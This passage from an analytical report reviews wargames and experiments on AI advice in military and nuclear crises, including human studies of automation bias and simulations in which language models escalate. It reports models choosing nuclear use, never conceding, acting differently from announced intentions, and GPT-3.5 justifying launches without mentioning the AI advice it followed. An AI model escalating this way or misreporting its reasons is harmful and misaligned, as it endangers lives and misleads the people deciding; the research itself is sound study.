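| China's posture (second move) | Claims control of the seas around Taiwan | Calls for calm and pulls its boats back | Changed the response |

These experts responded to what China did, but they set much the same rules for a weapon whether it might be wrong 1 per cent or 30 per cent of the time. There are two reasons to doubt that this shows poor calibration.

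One limitation is the small number of teams, which may have hidden an effect of accuracy. If the teams split evenly, there were 24 for each level of accuracy. If 12 of the 24 with the less accurate weapon let the AI choose targets, and 17 of the 24 with the more accurate one did, the gap of 21 percentage points would matter to a navy but would not be statistically significant. In an earlier analysis of the first 107 players, Lamparth and colleagues found that accuracy tended to affect the rules, but this result was not statistically significant either. They report no effect in the full sample.

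The other reason is that giving both weapons the same rules may have been sensible. If the system assessed 300 contacts over those three days, the less accurate version would get 45 to 90 wrong, and the more accurate version would still get 3 to 15 wrong. A single mistaken shot could set off the crisis in the second move. The briefing also gave a single accuracy figure that didn't separate false alarms, which could kill Chinese sailors, from missed threats, which could kill Americans. A team that mainly feared killing someone by mistake might reasonably have kept a person in charge of firing at either accuracy level.

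Lamparth and colleagues also examined whether aggressive teams stayed aggressive. The probability of aggressive action in the second move was 94 per cent after aggressive choices in the first and 65 per cent after de-escalatory ones. The researchers defined aggression broadly. In the first move, they counted any order that allowed shooting as aggressive, apart from returning fire, even if people chose every target and approved every shot. In the second, they counted everything except diplomacy and economic incentives as aggressive, including gathering intelligence. They describe this classification as subjective and use it to compare groups of players. It is of little use for judging human oversight, because it puts a team that handed the whole decision to the AI in the same category as one that kept it entirely in human hands.

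A later session offers limited evidence of which setting players prefer. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes playing the Chinese side of the Hoover game in autumn 2025, with an AI that had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests. All the groups kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became. The organisers had scripted an accident in which the AI fired on an American ship anyway, so the players couldn't learn whether their precaution would have worked. The game measures how much authority people are willing to give a machine before a crisis, but no player has to accept or reject a single machine-selected target within a few seconds.

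### The language models' choices

Lamparth and colleagues gave the same game to three of OpenAI's language models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since replaced. In each game, a single model played a whole team. For each move, it wrote a conversation of about a thousand words among six imaginary players, then chose the team's actions. The researchers ran 80 games for each set-up.

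| | Experts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, out of 21, with no significant difference from the experts | – | 16 | 10 | 9 |
| Probability of aggressive action in move two after aggressive choices in move one | 94% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| The same after de-escalatory choices in move one | 65% | 85% | 73% | 86% |

Among the other actions, all three models chose "hold fire unless fired upon" more often than the experts did. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than the experts to use the AI weapon, provided that it only picked the targets and a person decided whether to fire.

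The models also differed. GPT-3.5 was 23 percentage points more likely than GPT-4 to order fire on Chinese vessels and 52 points more likely to call up civilian reserves. GPT-3.5 ordered fire on Chinese vessels 17 points more often when the briefing included the President's three priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalating. An officer who consulted a model like this could get quite different advice depending on which product the armed forces had bought and how a staff member had phrased the question.

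In the simulated conversations, the players made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Telling the model that every player was a strict pacifist, or an "aggressive sociopath", did not significantly change its choices. Officers who ask an AI to simulate absent colleagues may therefore get what looks like a debate without any real opposition.

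Language models have not been the more aggressive players in every game. Jaffer and Jones (2024), in *Artificial Instinct*, gave a similar Taiwan Strait crisis to a committee of people and a committee run on GPT-4. According to NSI, the George Mason University institute that published their report, the people consistently escalated while the AI played defensively. Only one human committee played, so a few bold members could account for the result.

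Newer models have escalated much further in games without people, including the simulated nuclear crises in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). But in a small set of such games that League and Dawson ran for *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), the models found peaceful ways out until one side received the explicit goal of settling a border dispute on its own terms. A model's aggression in one game is therefore weak evidence of what it would recommend in another. Because the people and the models in the Stanford and Hoover game played separately, that game can't show whether the experts would have followed or rejected a model's more aggressive suggestions.

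### A rival whose AI is a mystery

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, varied what players knew about the other side's AI. It ran two tabletop exercises in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a crisis among three invented states. The players advised Green, which has a treaty with Orange. Orange has a maritime dispute with Purple, and both Green and Purple have nuclear weapons.

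CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups in separate rooms. Both groups knew that Purple used AI. One group learned from its intelligence briefing how Purple's AI compared with Green's, while the other did not know how far Purple had built AI into its decision-making.

Purple's scripted moves grew more violent each round. In the first round, the players faced a standoff and chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic measures at six levels of severity. In the second, Purple fired missiles at two of Orange's bases and killed four Green advisers. In the third, it struck Green's own airfields, early-warning radars and satellites with conventional weapons and threatened to use nuclear ones. In the last two rounds, the players chose a military response and the part of Purple's military network it should hit.

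| Decision | Purple's AI known | Purple's AI unknown | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools chosen in round one | A mix | A mix | No |
| Average severity in round one | Similar | Similar | No |
| Part of Purple's network to attack | More often its decision-making systems | More often its weapons | No |
| Perceived risk of nuclear escalation | Similar | Similar | No |
| Conventional response in round three | Limited strikes | Stronger strikes | Yes |

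Knowing about the rival's AI thus made no clear difference to whether players chose military or other tools. Nobody in either group relied on military measures alone. The averages may hide a difference in how the groups played. When Purple's AI was unknown, 60 per cent of first-round choices were of middling severity (level three of six), compared with 36 per cent when it was known. Players who knew about the AI picked more of the mildest measures, reasoning that a capable system would notice a faint signal. Those who did not know used stronger moves to test how Purple would react.

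The one significant effect came after Purple attacked Green directly. Players who did not understand Purple's AI struck back harder, but stayed below the nuclear threshold. They called this "escalating to de-escalate" and hoped a strong conventional strike would make up for their lack of intelligence about the enemy. The other group kept its strikes limited, and some players in it said they were trying to signal to Purple's algorithms as well as its leaders.

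A government that can't tell how fast or how sensibly a rival's AI systems will react may decide to strike first and harder. Escalation could plausibly happen this way even if no AI gives bad advice. CSIS therefore recommends that intelligence agencies find out how rivals use AI and that nuclear powers discuss the subject before a crisis.

However, the statistical support for it is weak. CSIS reports six comparisons between the groups, counting the perceived nuclear risk in rounds two and three separately. With six independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 26 per cent. Players in each room also discussed the crisis together, so one persuasive former general could have swayed a whole group. Lin-Greenberg would count such a group as a single observation. By that standard CSIS has far fewer than 29 observations, and the difference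 in round three might be due to who was in which room.

The CSIS design also can't show whether AI is inherently escalatory, because both groups faced a rival with AI. CSIS argues that if AI were inherently escalatory, the two groups would have behaved differently in the first round. But a general tendency of AI to frighten people into escalating would have affected both groups equally. To detect it, CSIS would have needed a third group facing a rival without AI. It does list "no AI/ML capability" among the conditions that future games should include.

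### The argument over wargames as experiments

League and Dawson think weaknesses like these are common. Most of the self-described analytical wargames they have reviewed did not properly measure statistical significance, account for biases or run enough baseline games for comparison. Players have different backgrounds and may be tired or distracted. Games also give people a strong bias towards action, because someone who has given up a morning to play wants to do something, whereas a real official can often wait. The lack of real stakes may add to this bias, and Lin-Greenberg accepts that players may take more risks in a game than in real life.

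Random assignment partly protects a comparison from the bias towards action, because the bias affects both groups. If the bias made every team 20 percentage points more likely to strike, the difference between the groups would be unchanged. The overall strike rate would still be misleading, so the 94 per cent in the Stanford and Hoover game is not a reliable forecast of what a US administration would do. But if nearly every team acts aggressively whatever it reads about the AI, any effect of the AI would be hard to detect, and a finding of no effect would be weak evidence that there is none.

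The shortage of runs is harder to fix. A researcher needs roughly 90 teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 70 per cent in the share of teams that choose a given action. If teams were the size of the Stanford and Hoover teams, a single comparison would require about 800 expert players. Lamparth and colleagues recruited 214, which is a large number for this kind of work.

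Some professional wargamers reject the demand for statistics. In *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025) of the US Naval War College argue that wargames produce qualitative insight into how people decide under stress, and that looking for quantitative rigour in them misunderstands the method, like criticising a historian for not using regression analysis. They also warn that people often accept without question a computer model's ruling on whether a ship survives a missile attack, although they would argue with a human umpire. If this is right, using AI to work out the results of each move can itself produce automation bias among a wargame's players.

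Their defence works well for exploratory games, but it doesn't justify claims about cause and effect. CSIS describes its games as a randomised control trial and reports which differences were significant, so it is fair to judge them by the standards of a trial. A game that is too small can't show whether or not AI causes escalation.

The better argument for these games is that players explain their reasoning to one another. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, write that a game's value lies in how and why players reach a decision as well as in the decision itself. They also consider games arguably more realistic than surveys, because players' choices have consequences within the game. In the CSIS exercises, some players realised that cutting Purple's communications might be dangerous, because its algorithms would keep advising its leaders using old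 information. A questionnaire asking people to rate the risk of an attack from one to six would not have recorded that reasoning. Such remarks still need some caution, because people don't always know why they made a choice and a note-taker can't write down everything.

Lin-Greenberg's seven games suggested why officers hold back after losing a drone, and his survey of 158 officers tested whether the pattern held in a larger group. Neither Lamparth and colleagues nor CSIS reports a similar survey, so their games are best used as a source of hypotheses about AI and escalation. The most interesting hypothesis is that officials who don't understand a rival's AI will use more force.

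*Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) proposes using the same kind of game to study AI as an adviser. Researchers would run a crisis many times and vary whether the players have AI decision support. Rautenbach argues that small changes in the information leaders see, or in the time they have to think, may matter more than fully autonomous weapons. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a case from spring 2026, reported by CNN, that fits this concern. A US military analyst used a language model to produce an intelligence report indicating that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship.

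## A simulated nuclear warning in which the AI advises a first strike

An undergraduate thesis experiment has already done on a small scale what Rautenbach proposes. It placed 113 people in a simulated nuclear crisis, gave AI advice to some of them, and compared how many in each group ordered a nuclear strike. Their position resembled that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false, but unlike Petrov they could order a launch. The participants' average age was 27, and 68 per cent reported no significant relevant expertise. Only 7 per cent had expertise in nuclear security, and 9 per cent had some connection with the armed forces.

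Each participant faced five crises between the United States and North Korea. The screen showed 25 warning indicators, which ranged from nothing abnormal to a sudden near-silence in communications that might mean the enemy was preparing to attack. Participants had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. They could check the evidence, but only quickly, because they had about four seconds per indicator.

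Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment based on the same 25 indicators. They believed it came from a language model trained on military data, but the researcher controlled its content. The first four crises were practice rounds, after which participants learned whether North Korea had attacked. In one of these groups, the AI's assessment roughly matched the outcome every time. In the other, the AI failed once, giving a risk that was clearly too high when the indicators pointed to a low one.

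In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked calm, but the AI estimated a 67 per cent chance of a North Korean attack and recommended a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

| | No AI | AI right in all four practice rounds | AI wrong in one practice round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 35 | 44 |
| Launched a strike | 3 | 11 | 4 |
| Launch rate | 8.8% | 31.4% | 9.1% |
| 95% confidence interval | 3–23% | 19–48% | 4–21% |

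The thesis reports the launch rates, and the head counts can be worked out from them because only one set of group sizes adds up to 113 and produces all three percentages. These counts also give the reported p-value of 0.967 for the difference between the first and last groups.

### How uncertain the differences are

People with the reliable AI launched 3.6 times as often as people without one, but because the groups were small, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 12. The gap was 23 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 40. If just one of the 11 people who launched with the reliable AI had held fire, the difference would no longer be significant at the usual 5 per cent level on Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples.

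The gap between the two AI groups is about as large and as uncertain, at 22 points with an interval of 5 to 40. This is reasonable evidence that one visible failure made people less willing to strike on the AI's advice. The evidence that it removed the AI's influence altogether is much weaker. Launch rates with the failed AI and with no AI are almost identical, but the interval for the difference runs from 15 points lower to 14 points higher. If the failed AI had still persuaded one person in ten to launch, this experiment would probably have missed it.

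The experiment also can't show whether seeing the AI fail made people better judges of its warnings or simply made them ignore it. The failure during practice was a false alarm in a calm situation, and the final round, a few minutes later, appeared to be another. Rejecting all the AI's warnings would therefore have worked as well as examining this one. Telling these apart would have required another final round in which the AI correctly detected an attack that was hard to see in the indicators. People who had learned only to distrust the AI would have ignored that warning too. The thesis recommends showing operators such failures in training, but without that round, it's unclear whether the training would also lead them to ignore correct warnings.

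### Bias or reasonable updating

It made sense to pay attention to the AI because it had been right four times out of four, although the thesis describes the higher launch rate as automation bias. A simple calculation shows how much that record could influence a reasonable person.

Suppose a participant starts with no idea how accurate the AI is and treats every level of accuracy as equally likely. The standard estimate is then:

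expected accuracy = (correct rounds + 1) ÷ (rounds + 2)

After four correct rounds out of four, this gives 5/6, or 83 per cent. After three out of four, it gives 4/6, or 67 per cent. If the AI is equally accurate whether or not an attack is coming, a warning from the first AI is five times as likely before a real attack as it is when there is none (5/6 ÷ 1/6). For the second AI it is only twice as likely. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

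odds of attack after the warning = odds before it × 5 (or × 2 for the AI that failed)

A participant who thinks there is a 25 per cent chance of attack starts with odds of 1 to 3. A warning from the reliable AI raises them to 5 to 3.

| Participant's own estimate | After a warning from the reliable AI | After a warning from the AI that failed once |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 18% |
| 25% | 63% | 40% |

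Across all the crises, participants tended to launch once they put the chance of an attack above roughly 61 per cent. Someone who initially put it at 25 per cent would therefore strike if the reliable AI advised it, but not if the other AI did. The results show this pattern, which can occur without any bias.

The calculation favors the participants, however, because it treats the AI's warning as new evidence. The AI had only the same 25 indicators that they did, so its warning should have changed their minds only if they thought it read those indicators better than they could. If it merely agreed with the indicators in the practice rounds, its perfect record gave them little basis for deciding which to believe when the two conflicted. Participants who took in the calm indicators and then moved most of the way to the AI's figure were probably giving it too much weight.

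Believing a warning is also different from acting on it. If participants fully accepted the AI's 67 per cent estimate and struck, they would still be taking a one in three chance of launching a nuclear attack on a country that was not about to attack. Participants may have been too ready to strike at that level of risk, but this would be a fault in how they weighed the consequences rather than in how they used the AI. The AI gave both a probability and a recommendation, so the experiment can't show which influenced participants. A version in which the AI gave only the probability would help to settle this.

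It is worrying that 11 of the 35 people ordered a nuclear strike when the evidence in front of them suggested the situation was calm. The other 24 refused, so most people did not simply follow the AI's recommendation.

### The missing human adviser

The experiment compares AI advice with no advice, so it can't show that people deferred because the adviser was a machine, as the thesis acknowledges. To test this, a fourth group could have received the same 67 per cent and the same recommendation from a human analyst who had also been right four times. If about 31 per cent of that group had launched, the cause would be deference to advisers with good records, and replacing the AI with a person would not help. If only 10 per cent had launched, the cause would be how people treat machines.

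A human adviser may have been at least as persuasive. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a tabletop exercise on AI in nuclear command systems, which was part of a project sponsored by the US State Department. The players expressed more confidence in human advice than in machine advice, and tended to discount the AI tools' advice. Wehsener and colleagues do not measure the gap, and they wonder whether unfamiliarity with AI caused it. The exercise took place before most officials had much experience with language models, so the gap may well have narrowed since.

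### Whether real leaders would defer more or less

The thesis gives reasons to expect less deference in a real crisis. People may rely on advice to save effort, and would presumably make more effort if millions of lives depended on the decision. Senior decision-makers may be more sceptical of AI than the participants were, and more reluctant than the general public to use nuclear weapons.

The paper also gives reasons to expect more deference outside the simulation. Stress, complexity and time pressure all make it harder to think independently. A real system might analyse thousands of indicators that no person could check. Operators might also have months or years of good experience with it, instead of four rounds.

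The last of these could matter most. By the formula above, an AI that had been right 100 times out of 100 would have an expected accuracy of 101/102, and its warning would multiply the odds of an attack by 101. Someone who thought an attack 2 per cent likely would then put it at 67 per cent. But a real warning system would build almost all of that record by correctly reporting, on quiet days, that nothing was happening. This is good evidence that it rarely raises false alarms in peacetime. An operator could easily assume that the system is just as reliable in a crisis, but the record is poor evidence of that, because unusual military movements are common in a crisis and most of them are not attacks.

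### Two things determine the effect on escalation

The thesis fixed the AI's advice in the final round and measured how many people followed it. In real crises the advice would vary, so the effect on escalation depends both on how often the AI recommends force and on how far people go along with it:

strike rate = (share of crises in which the AI advises a strike × strike rate after that advice) + (share in which it advises restraint × strike rate after that advice)

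Whether deference to an AI makes strikes more or less common can depend on how often the AI advises one. Suppose leaders strike in 9 per cent of crises without AI and in 31 per cent when an AI advises it, as in the experiment, and that advice to hold back lowers the rate to 6 per cent, a figure invented for this example. If the AI advises a strike in one crisis out of ten and holding back in the rest, the overall rate is 0.1 × 31 + 0.9 × 6, or 8.5 per cent, slightly lower than without the AI. If it advises a strike in two out of ten, the rate rises to 11 per cent. Even in the first case, some of the strikes would occur in crises where leaders would have held fire without the AI.

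### What language models choose in nuclear crises

The best-known evidence on the first of these factors comes from Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who ran 21 games between language models for *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Newer models have since replaced all three. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

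| Highest level reached, as a share of each model's games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Under Payne's rules, nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming more severe. This caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars in the last row. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded but limited nuclear campaign in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

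The most quoted figure, that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of games, may also be too high. Threatening strategic strikes ranks above tactical use on Payne's scale, so a model that made the threat counted as crossing the tactical threshold even if it fired nothing. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) adds to the confusion by giving the same figure for games in which both sides made nuclear signals.

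The models' failure to back down is harder to discount. Eight of the available actions were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in 329 turns. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. The rules may partly explain this, because they generally gave territory to whichever side escalated further. GPT-5.2 showed restraint in games without a deadline and lost every such game it played against another model. A model that could detect this pattern had a reason to escalate that a real leader might not have.

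GPT-5.2 escalated much further when it faced a deadline. Its typical peak level of escalation rose from nuclear posturing in open-ended games to beyond the threat of strategic strikes in games with a time limit. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Even so, a military that tested an AI adviser only in slow-moving crises could badly misjudge what it would recommend in a fast one.

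Earlier models also escalated. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models in three scenarios. In each simulation, a single model ran all eight nations, which chose from 27 actions over 14 turns. All five models showed some sudden escalation that was hard to predict, and most escalated even when the game began without a conflict. In rare cases, a model used nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues also warned that human decision-makers might come to carry out AI proposals with little thought, leaving the AI effectively in charge.

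Panda and Reddie offer a plausible explanation for this aggression. Published writing on nuclear strategy contains much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. A model trained on public text would therefore learn the threats but not the doubts. Panda and Reddie object to using such games to predict how people would behave, but the games may still be useful for studying what an AI adviser might propose.

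A more serious limitation is that Payne's models played leaders who wanted to win, whereas an adviser answers questions for somebody else. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this role. It asked eight models to recommend one of five responses, from no escalation to nuclear use, in 76 escalation scenarios. Each model answered each version of a scenario five times. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Gemini recommended actual use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation.

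These figures suggest that a model would seldom give the advice used in the thesis experiment, at least when asked a single question with a fixed list of answers. But all five runs gave the same answer on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, so two officers who asked the same model the same question could easily get different recommendations. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

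A model's advice may also reflect another system's mistake. In the thesis, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 took the same test as the human participants, ten times in each condition. Neither model launched in the final round without the AI's advice. With advice from the reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched nine times and GPT-4 four times. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 explained its decision by saying that the indicators looked dangerous and did not mention the advice. In any chain of AI systems, a commander could see a warning and a separate analysis that seemed to confirm it, with no sign that the analysis had simply followed the warning.

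### Whether leaders would follow the advice

AI could influence a decision to use nuclear weapons even if a person makes it. Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that models are already "advising and shaping the discussion of human strategists". Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of nuclear use, but such a promise does not limit what those people read before deciding. Some writers doubt that AI will ever have much influence over these decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that using nuclear weapons will always be a matter of politics and war, and that AI does not hold the position such studies give it.

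A more recent simulation gave groups AI forecasts and warnings during a nuclear crisis. Pogrebna and Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, describe a workshop whose participants included strategic analysts, former military advisers and behavioural scientists. Each group went through the same crisis three times. The first round had no disruptive technology, the second added deepfakes, AI-generated misinformation and cyber-attacks, and the third added AI warnings about where bias might affect the group's judgement.

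The groups tended to welcome the AI's output when it matched their expectations and set it aside when it did not. One participant said, "It confirmed what we were already thinking." Pogrebna and Paul give no counts, and much of their evidence is participants' reflections on how real leaders might behave. Every group also played the rounds in the same order, so any improvement in the third round could have come from practice.

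If leaders trust AI selectively, aggressive advice would be most dangerous when they were already inclined to strike, and a calm group might ignore it. This could also explain why the thesis participants split. The 11 who launched may have been uneasy about the indicators before they looked at the AI's figure. An experimenter could test this by asking participants for their own estimate before showing them the advice.

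An AI could also contribute to escalation without recommending it. One workshop participant pointed out that if an AI forecast a low probability of conflict, leaders could be tempted to make bolder moves than they otherwise would.

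## Aircraft identification by cadets and the public

The nuclear experiment had no human adviser to compare with the AI. An earlier and much larger study did, and its simpler task had a known right answer. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, then gave them advice from either an AI or a human analyst. They ran the survey in 2022 with about 1,000 people in each of nine countries: Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States. A journal published the final version of the paper in 2024.

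Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to think that the public would do this task differently from the junior military personnel who do it in practice. In May 2025, they and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same task to cadets at West Point, which trains future US Army officers. The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as similar members of the public.

### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most. People who know nothing about it may be wary, and people who know a lot have learned its limits, but people in between may feel confident without knowing enough to see the problems. This is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

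The researchers measured participants' knowledge of AI with two quiz questions, familiarity by how much they had heard or read about AI, and experience by whether they had programmed or used AI applications. They combined the three measures into an index of AI background and estimated how often participants changed their answer after receiving AI advice.

| | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
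|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The pattern fits the theory, but these figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. They show who was most easily swayed, not necessarily who deferred too much. Some evidence suggests that knowledge of AI also improved the changes people made. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased.

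The fall at the top of the scale is less certain than the rise. Only 25 of about 9,000 people answered both quiz questions fully correctly. The published coefficients give the combined index's 16 per cent only at a score of 1, but nobody scored above 0.86. At 0.86 they give 19 or 20 per cent, about the same as for people with no AI background. The simple averages do fall well above the middle of the scale, so the curve may be real, but the most knowledgeable participants were probably no harder to sway than the least knowledgeable.

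*Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) also linked knowledge to better use of AI, finding a correlation of 0.37 between undergraduates' programming literacy and their effective use of AI advice. The study covered programming tasks, where that literacy directly helps people check the answer, but it may not help them recognise aircraft.

### One trial at West Point

Kahn and colleagues emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey. The median completion time was 12 minutes, and cadets who finished earned a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of the course's points. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

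Participants first learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. Then they did ten real trials, with either ten or seven seconds to look at each aircraft.

Suppose a cadet marks an aircraft as friendly. A message then says that an AI algorithm has identified it as an enemy, and that the algorithm either has had "extensive testing and training" on such aircraft or is "still undergoing testing". The cadet sees the first answer again and gives a final one. In other trials, the advice comes from a human analyst but is otherwise worded identically. In about one trial in nine, participants are told that their team could not be reached, and their first answer stands.

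The survey randomly varied the adviser, the label and whether the advice was right. The first five trials were easier, with enough of the aircraft visible to check the answer. In the other five, one of the three features was completely hidden, so participants could not detect some of the wrong advice. The main results therefore come from the first five trials.

The advice was right only about half the time, which is no better than chance when there are two possible answers. The AI described as well tested was wrong as often as the one described as still in testing. Participants knew neither of these things. The results are therefore better evidence of how readily people change their minds than of how well they would work with a good system.

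### Two measures of over-deference

Kahn and colleagues report two pairs of percentages for how often people followed wrong AI advice, and the percentages in the second pair are about twice those in the first.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easy trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Trials in which the person switched to a wrong AI answer | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
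| Predicted rate when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The first pair of rates is calculated over all easy trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. The second pair comes from a statistical model that uses only the trials in which the AI was wrong. The AI was wrong about half the time, so leaving out the other trials roughly doubles the rates. The model also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI, which changes the figures slightly.

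The second pair is the better one to quote because it is closer to the over-deference rate defined earlier and better shows how often people accept a bad recommendation. The first pair includes trials in which the recommendation was good, so it depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI had been wrong in one trial out of ten and people had behaved in the same way, the first measure would have fallen below 1 per cent for cadets and below 2 per cent for the public.

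The gap between the groups is fairly well supported, though its size is uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are 4 to 12 per cent for cadets, whose result is based on only 20 mistakes, and 15 to 21 per cent for the public. After the adjustments, cadets had about 61 per cent lower odds of following wrong advice than the public, but the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 81 per cent.

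### The 44 per cent under-use figure

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of easy trials, and the public in 45.1 per cent. They conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, and that whatever protected cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to take good advice. However, these figures appear to include people who already agreed with the AI.

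The problem comes from defining "following" advice as switching to match it. If a cadet correctly marks an aircraft as friendly and the AI agrees, the cadet is right to keep the answer, but under this definition that looks like refusing to follow correct advice. Such trials did occur. The appendix shows a sample screen in which an analyst calls an aircraft friendly after the participant has already done so.

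The paper describes looking for trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but the totals don't fit that restriction. Each cadet had five easy trials, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 easy trials with AI advice. The reported total is 516, about twice as many as there would be if only disagreements were counted.

In most of the cadets' trials that the researchers counted as algorithm aversion, the cadet was almost certainly right from the start. The AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials, and the researchers counted 229 of these as aversion. If all 229 were real rejections, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong in at least 89 per cent of the 258 trials. Their first answers were actually right 77 per cent of the time.

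*Adjust for Trust* (2025) avoids this problem by calculating over-reliance and under-reliance only from cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. The West Point paper doesn't publish those counts, but a rough estimate is possible if we assume that the AI was right in exactly half the trials and that people's first answers were as accurate as they were during practice (77 per cent for cadets, 52 per cent for the public).

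| Estimated easy trials in which the person and the AI first disagreed | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, person kept the wrong answer | 30 of 59 (51%) | 304 of 382 (80%) |
| AI wrong, person switched to the wrong answer | 20 of 199 (10%) | 143 of 414 (35%) |

The calculation of the cadets' first figure starts with the 258 trials in which the AI was right. The cadets would already have been right in 199 of them, so they would have disagreed with the AI in the other 59. Subtracting those 199 from the 229 trials coded as aversion leaves 30 real rejections.

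These estimates are uncertain, especially the 51 per cent. If the AI had been right in 12 more or 12 fewer of the cadets' trials, which could easily happen by chance, that figure would be about 34 or 70 per cent. The public's first answers may also have been better in the easy trials than in practice. If 65 per cent of those answers were right, the public's rates would be 72 and 28 per cent.

As a share of the opportunities for each, under-use still looks more common than over-deference, but the gap is much smaller than in the published figures. The cadets may have made about 30 under-use mistakes rather than the published 229, while the number of over-deference mistakes stays at 20.

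The estimates also cast doubt on the finding that both groups under-used the AI equally. Cadets seem to have accepted its corrections about half the time and its mistakes about a tenth of the time. The public accepted corrections no more readily than mistakes. This would make the cadets better at telling good advice from bad, a stronger result in their favour than Kahn and colleagues claim. Kahn and colleagues could settle the matter by publishing the results for disagreements alone.

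The 44 per cent figure is not good evidence of how common under-use is in military work, but that does not mean under-use is rare. An Israeli study of strike recommendations also found it.

People can also make better decisions by relying on AI more, even if they are no better at judging its advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75 per cent of the time, and people who overrode it were more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one. Different ways of presenting its advice raised appropriate reliance from 61.8 to 66.9 per cent, mainly because people followed the AI more often rather than because they got better at spotting its errors. At West Point, where the advice was right half the time, following it more often would not have helped.

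### Testing labels

How often cadets changed their answers depended on how well tested their adviser was described as being, but hardly on whether it was described as a human or a machine. Both descriptions had little effect on the public. These figures cover all trials with advice, whether the advice was right or wrong.

| Share of answers changed | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
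| Adviser still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| AI adviser | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human adviser | 6.1% | 11.1% |

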